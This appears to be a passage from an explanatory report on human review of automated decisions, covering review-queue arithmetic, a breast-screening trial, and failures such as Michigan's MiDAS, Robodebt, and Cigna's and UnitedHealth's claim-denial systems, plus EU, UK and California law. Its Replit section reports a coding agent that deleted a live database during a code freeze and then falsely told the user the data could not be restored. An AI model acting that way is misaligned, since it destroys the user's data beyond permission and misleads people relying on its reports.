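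Blocking can also do harm. A family whose home has burned down needs a hotel that night, and for them an unanswered claim is the same as a refusal. The insurer could let the system pay a small emergency advance and leave the rest of the claim for a handler. The right default depends on which mistake the insurer can repair more easily, so the insurer has to set a default for each kind of action.

The time limit also has to suit the queue. If cases normally wait 45 minutes, a 30-minute limit will send many of them to a second reviewer who is just as busy. Some cases may then reach two people, which makes the queue longer.

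### Resuming without acting on old facts

The system also has to save its state while it waits. In one method AWS describes, the workflow pauses and sends a token to the approval program, which returns the token with the reviewer's decision. The workflow then continues from where it paused.

By then, the facts may have changed. A handler might approve a payment at 3 p.m. based on information collected at 9 a.m. In between, the customer could have withdrawn the claim, or a colleague could have paid it. Neither AWS page includes a step for this, but the insurer can add one:

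1. When the gate escalates the claim, record the facts that the decision depends on, such as the claim's status, the policy and the bank details.
2. When the handler approves, retrieve those facts again and compare them with the record.
3. If an important fact has changed, cancel the approval and send the claim back with the change highlighted.
4. If nothing has changed, lock the claim, check its status once more and make the payment under a unique reference number, so that the bank rejects a duplicate.

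The comparison should cover only facts that could change the decision. If every new note in the file cancelled an approval, handlers would keep reviewing the same claims.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 cases a day, escalates 5% of them and needs six minutes for each review. That is 500 reviews, or 50 hours of work, a day. Seven handlers who each review for eight hours a day have 56 hours available, so they are busy 89% of the time.

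Six spare hours may sound comfortable, but cases arrive at irregular intervals. When none arrives, a handler sits idle and can't save that time for the next rush. Suppose a single handler receives cases at random times and takes six minutes on average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review starts is then

6 × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes,

where *u* is the share of time that the handler is busy. The wait is 6 minutes at 50%, 54 minutes at 90% and almost ten hours at 99%. It climbs steeply because the spare capacity, 1 − *u*, is in the denominator. Moving from 90% to 95% halves the spare capacity and roughly doubles the wait.

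If each of the seven handlers had a separate queue, the average wait at 89% would be 50 minutes. With a shared queue, where each case goes to whoever is free first, it is about six minutes. The table assumes seven handlers, a shared queue, and unfinished cases that carry over to the next day.

| Cases escalated | Reviews a day | Hours needed | Handlers' load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
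| 4% | 400 | 40 | 71% | 1 minute |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 89% | 6 minutes |
| 5.5% | 550 | 55 | 98% | 45 minutes |
| 6% | 600 | 60 | 107% | Keeps growing |

A new trigger that escalates one more case in 200 raises the wait from six minutes to 45. If it escalates one more in 100, the backlog grows by 40 reviews each working day and reaches 800 after 20 days. The insurer therefore has to estimate how many cases a trigger will add before switching it on. Storms will add more cases.

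Handlers can keep an overloaded queue short by reviewing faster. To clear 600 cases, they would have to cut each review from 6 minutes to 5.6, a change hardly anybody would notice. If the gate escalated 10% of cases, they would have less than three and a half minutes for each. Handlers under time pressure are more likely to approve a claim, because approving usually takes one click and refusing requires them to find and explain the error.

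A short queue can mean either that handlers have enough time or that they have stopped reading carefully. AWS recommends monitoring queue length, but the insurer should also track how long reviews take and how many planted errors the handlers catch.

### Two queues that outgrew their reviewers

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use AI to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company says the bottleneck is its human capacity to validate findings.

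Confirmed flaws then wait in a second queue for the software's maintainers to repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 fixes recorded after seven months. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by November. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

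KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it understates the number of repairs. Even so, a faster search mostly lengthens the queue if the number of people checking and repairing stays the same. Anthropic's new scanning service may move some of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

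He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a software company that set out to double each engineer's output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
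| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Almost all the extra human reviews were therefore silent approvals. Some of these reviews may have been careful, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

Quality didn't visibly fall. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of repairs. Those measures can miss faults that nobody has found yet, and this was one company with generous AI budgets. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer so that the choice doesn't depend on who is busy.

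Public software projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of changes from developers who ran fleets of agents. AI use can't be the only cause of the gap, because only about 50% of these developers' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

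### Breast-cancer screening

The best evidence on routing cases to people comes from breast-cancer screening, where researchers have tested a design in a large randomized trial. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan. In Germany, they work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

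Double reading is expensive because the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed a second radiologist. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. If the software failed to process a scan, it went to standard double reading, a sensible default.

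The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but they were told to read each scan without the marks first. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer was likely should make the radiologists miss fewer cancers, and knowing that it was unlikely should make them raise fewer false alarms.

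The first four rows of results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
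| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The method therefore passed the test, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

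Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The number of lowest-grade cancers that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue did not increase, but the number of lowest-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how much patients benefit.

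Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7% of scans with a risk score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers detected. Scans scoring 1 to 7 contained about one detected cancer per 5,000 scans. These counts leave out any cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, so they aren't enough to justify no longer showing the low-scoring scans to radiologists.

The radiologists were told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. A person read every scan, so the system had zero coverage in the sense used for the insurer's gate. Its savings came from using one reader instead of two. The insurer could copy this by having two handlers review its riskiest claims and one review the rest, but the trial doesn't support paying claims that nobody has reviewed.

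The trial also tested the score, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* includes outside comment that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of scanner in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

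Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to add a reader rather than remove one. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This design doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but unlike a rule that escalates only disagreements between the radiologists, it can catch a cancer that both missed.

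## What happened where the check was missing or ineffective

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every scan, whatever the software's score. The systems in this section had no such safeguard, or one that did very little. Two governments wrongly accused people of fraud or of owing money, two American health insurers face lawsuits over refusals to pay, and a coding agent deleted a company's live data. Most of these systems were far simpler than a language model, but each produced outputs that somebody should have checked. In this section, a false accept means a wrong accusation, debt, refusal or command that took effect.

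### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013, the computer system MiDAS decided which people in Michigan had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently, and the state penalized them. In most cases, a finding of fraud took effect without any check. Bridge Michigan reports that the state intended the system to work without human oversight. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup until August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007.

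People accused of fraud could appeal, but only if they knew about the accusation. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the notices sent in 2014 inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld.

The Unemployment Insurance Agency then re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases its system had flagged, and found no fraud in 93% of the cases it re-examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of all the rest. The agency finished a larger review in August 2017. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an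 article by the state's small-business association, gives the figures.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The cases concerned 49,910 people. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), these people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. About 44,000 wrong findings had therefore stood because nobody challenged them. Appeal results had suggested an even higher error rate, 92%, but people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal.

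Even where an investigator had taken part, the agency had to reverse 44% of the findings. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the system may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

A reversal meant that the finding of fraud couldn't stand, but it didn't always lead to a refund. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), while the review was still under way, that it owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. The refunds eventually came to $20.8 million.

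The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. It settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the settlement made binding the practices the agency had adopted since August 2015. In Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, Wanda Stokes, who ran the state department above the agency, defends its response but not the automatic decisions themselves. She says officials examined every part of the unemployment system and fixed the problems with advice from national experts.

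Auditing a random sample would have exposed the problem almost immediately. If 85% of the system's findings were wrong, a sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal. The scheme began in 2015 and covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

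Robodebt compared the income that people on benefits had to report every fortnight with the tax office's total for the whole year, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. The scheme spread the yearly total evenly across the year and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

Suppose somebody earns $26,000 from July to December, loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. This person correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The average over the year's 26 fortnights is $1,000, so the calculation wrongly shows $13,000 of undeclared income. The division is correct, but the average matches a person's real income only if they earn the same amount every fortnight, which people who claim unemployment benefits are especially unlikely to do.

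Robodebt tested for a gap between a person's averaged income and their reported income. Almost anyone who had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest would show such a gap, so the test would pass nearly every debt, whether or not it was correct.

Staff could have prevented many of the errors by asking employers when people had worked. Instead, recipients had to disprove their debts, which could mean finding payslips more than five years old. Some won at a tribunal, but each win cancelled only that person's debt and left the income-averaging rule in place for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019, even though the tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous decisions and oversight agencies had held several inquiries.

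In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

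The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes of expecting to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but being startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

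Scott Morrison was the minister for social services when the government adopted the proposal. As prime minister, he apologized for the scheme in June 2020, but in 2023 he rejected the commission's criticism of his part in it.

Robodebt's program did what its rule required, but the rule was wrong, so better software would not have fixed the problem. The institution kept using the rule after tribunals had explained why it was wrong.

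### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the US news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses, and a computer flags claims that don't match the list. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

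Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. That would take about 40 hours at the average speed, compared with 12,100 hours at the six minutes per review assumed earlier for the insurer's handlers.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many claims were worth no more than that, so Cigna paid them. PxDx made denials cheap by removing the review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would then deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim.

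Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate, 95% of the wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Patients bear the cost of those errors, so the insurer's calculation doesn't include it.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

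Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company told Hilton that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

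Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) argued that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment, and that no patient had identified a plan term that the denials violated. In its later answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

The most important ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, holding that the plan wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

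At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way. The judge also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits, because the patients had not shown which plan terms entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx. Cigna supplied evidence of this, and those patients had none to the contrary. Nobody has established how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

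### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns elderly patients who needed nursing care after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run as an alternative to ordinary Medicare. A UnitedHealth company, naviHealth, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate what care a patient will need. The patients allege that the program took the place of doctors in deciding when to stop paying for their care.

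In the lawsuit covered by the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the program's projections, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 for their own care. If the first allegation is true, the reviewers had no authority to disagree with the program, and giving them more time would not have helped.

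UnitedHealth denies this. In Today's General Counsel's *UnitedHealth Faces Lawsuit Over AI Use to Deny Medicare Claims*, the company calls nH Predict only a guide and says its decisions follow the rules of Medicare and the patient's plan. A spokesperson said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* that care staff use the tool to suggest what services patients should receive. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, received no coverage for care after a denial, but it denies nearly all the allegations about how it made such decisions.

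The patients in the case say nH Predict has a 90% error rate because nine out of ten appealed denials were later reversed. That figure covers only the denials that were appealed. If 50 of 1,000 denials were appealed and 45 were reversed, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 45 to 995, because nobody would have checked the other 950. In Michigan, most of the findings that nobody had appealed also turned out to be wrong, but that doesn't show that most of UnitedHealth's unappealed denials were wrong.

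A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding, but also accepts the company's evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. Because the rate covers all care after a hospital stay, it can't isolate nH Predict's effect. The increase also doesn't prove that more claims were wrongly refused.

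The court has so far allowed two claims to proceed, both based on documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In the March 2026 order, it required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care. It did not require the source code. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict actually decides coverage.

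Neither lawsuit has reached trial. The Cigna dates come from the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, and the UnitedHealth dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

| | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims that remain | Breach of duty to plan members; for one patient, unfair competition | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith |
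| Main question still open | Did doctors review the denials? | Did physicians or nH Predict decide? |
| Request to represent all affected patients | Proposed for 29 October 2026 | Due 31 December 2026 |
| Trial | 30 November 2027 under the earlier schedule | Ready around 6 December 2027 |

A second lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two groups of patients are sharing witnesses.

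### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but the agent ran a command that deleted the application's live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

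Lemkin noticed the damage, questioned the agent and posted its replies on the social network X. The agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is not a reliable explanation, because a model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

That second error could have done more lasting harm than the first, because a user who believed the agent would have abandoned a working backup. Whoever decides how to recover from an agent's mistake therefore needs a source of information other than the agent.

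Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and pointed out that Replit kept backups that users could restore with one click. The company began separating the database that agents use during development from the live one, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes but not make them.

Only an instruction to the agent protected the live data. Such an instruction isn't a gate, because the model that proposes the action also decides whether the instruction forbids it. A simple gate with a fixed rule against deleting live data during a freeze could have stopped the command.

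The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, and no outside investigator has published a technical account. These sources establish that the agent could reach the live database and that nothing stopped the command, but not why the model issued it.

### Model, rule or institution

One way to find which part of a system failed is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if that part had been perfect. Robodebt would have caused the same harm with a perfect calculator. A perfect fraud detector would have spared Michigan's claimants, but no real detector is perfect, and the agency had no routine check to measure how inaccurate its own was. At Replit, a more obedient model would have left the database alone, but denying the model access would have protected the database even from a less obedient one.

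| Case | Missing or weak check | Who had to correct the error | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | No gate in most cases; investigators let many errors through in the rest | The accused, often without proper notice | Fraud detector, rule and institution |
| Robodebt | A threshold that almost any uneven income would meet | The recipient, using old payslips | Rule and institution |
| PxDx, as alleged | Doctors without time to review | The patient, by appealing | Institution |
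| nH Predict, as alleged | Staff without authority to disagree | The patient, by appealing | Institution |
| Replit | No gate on destructive commands | The user, using a backup | Model and design of the system |

These problems also need different remedies, and buying a better model wouldn't solve any of them. An operator with no gate has to build one. A threshold that passes nearly everything needs calibrating on cases with known answers. Doctors who have 1.2 seconds for each claim need fewer claims, and staff who risk dismissal for disagreeing need protection more than training.

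When the people affected by errors have to get them corrected, the other failures are harder to see, because appeals, like complaints to the insurer, reveal only some of the errors. At Replit, the victim saw the damage himself and could publicly embarrass the company, which began making changes within days. Robodebt's recipients had to challenge their debts individually, and the scheme lasted for years.

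The two governments also had evidence of the problem before they accepted that their systems were wrong. Tribunals in Australia had repeatedly rejected averaging, and in Michigan nine out of ten appealed fraud findings had been overturned. An insurer can guard against this delay by having someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings decide in advance how many reversed denials will suspend automatic denials. If appeals overturn eight of the first ten denials under a new rule, for example, that person could send all further denials to claims handlers and have them recheck a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

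## What the law requires of human review

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely mainly on what their insurers promised about who would decide their claims. Some laws require human review even when a company hasn't promised it. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and in how much the reviewer has to do.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which would normally include refusing an insurance claim.

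A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter, so a health insurer would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

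According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. Having programmed or trained the system does not count as involvement.

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and erase some of it. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

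The Court held that the score was itself a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't have given one because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody complains.

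Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders depend on the score. A score that lenders often overrule might therefore not count as a decision, though the Court set no percentage for this.

### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

Suppose the insurer's model returns "deny" on 1,000 claims, 950 of them correctly, and a handler has to approve each denial. A handler who stops only the 50 wrong denials approves 95%. One who stops only a seventh of the wrong denials approves 99.3%, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. A court could describe all three as following the model in almost all cases.

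SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies here. But a handler who approves everything is hardly using the power to change the result, so the insurer would be unwise to assume that the handler's signature takes the denials outside Article 22. To show that the review is real, the insurer could produce records of how long handlers spent, which denials they reversed and how many planted errors they caught.

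If the model's output is the decision, the insurer also has to explain it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for failing to explain automated credit card refusals.

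The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Commission's proposal would let a company automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the Parliament come next. Until the member states and the Parliament agree on a new law, the current Article 22 applies.

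### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. In insurance, the high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but not the handling of claims, so the insurer's gate would probably fall outside it. Robodebt's averaging probably would too, even though it concerned public benefits, because the Act doesn't treat simple rules written entirely by people as AI.

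Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The left column summarizes the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The right column gives examples of how a designer might meet each requirement, none of which the Act prescribes.

| Overseers must be able to | A gate could provide |
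|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Measured error rates for each type of case |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Each reviewer's results on planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | The share of past outputs with this score that were right |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to refuse that needs no manager's permission |
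| Stop the system safely | A button that halts payments and keeps claims open |

The Act requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that employees risk dismissal for disagreeing with a program. Employees in that position would lack the necessary authority.

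Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but not to reduce it. A provider might therefore try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, although training and instructions don't reliably prevent the bias. The Act explicitly places this duty only on the provider, but the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that both providers and deployers should have to take measures that work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

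A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show that the reviewer relied too much on the system, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time recorded for each decision. The average of 1.2 seconds per denial in Cigna's internal documents would be such a sign.

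They also warn that the duty could encourage providers to design systems that people overrule too often. Those false rejects would harm deployers and anyone who had a correct decision overturned.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exempts some of the uses where a wrong match could do the most harm.

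The Act's recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each would confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm 12%. The errors of two people looking at the same blurred image and the same suggested name could easily be that correlated. Hiding the first person's verdict from the second would reduce the correlation, and so would giving one of them a different photograph.

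### The dates after the 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The regulation attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then, and the rest were still in development.

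Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 14. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but the regulation is unclear on this. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

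### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

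The UK's test for human review is more explicit than the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences. A British insurer may refuse property claims automatically if it tells customers about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general ban on fully automated decisions still applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

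California's SB 1120 is narrower and much stricter. It prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Signing a batch of denials without opening the files wouldn't meet that requirement, but the law sets no minimum time for a review.

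The ban doesn't mention approvals, so a Californian health insurer could probably let its gate accept "pay" verdicts automatically while sending every "deny" to a clinician. That would protect patients from refusals made by software alone, and the insurer would bear the cost of mistaken payments. The ban probably wouldn't have helped the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

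| Law | Decisions covered | Role of the human | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Takes a real part beforehand, or intervenes on request where an exception applies | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of high-risk AI systems | Can understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes on request | February 2026 |
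| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | Makes every denial | January 2025 |

### Green's objection

All four laws rest on the assumption that the person can do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies based on the same assumption and concluded that the evidence contradicts it. Green also argues that if people can't catch the errors, requiring them to review decisions makes a faulty system look safe and lets governments and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

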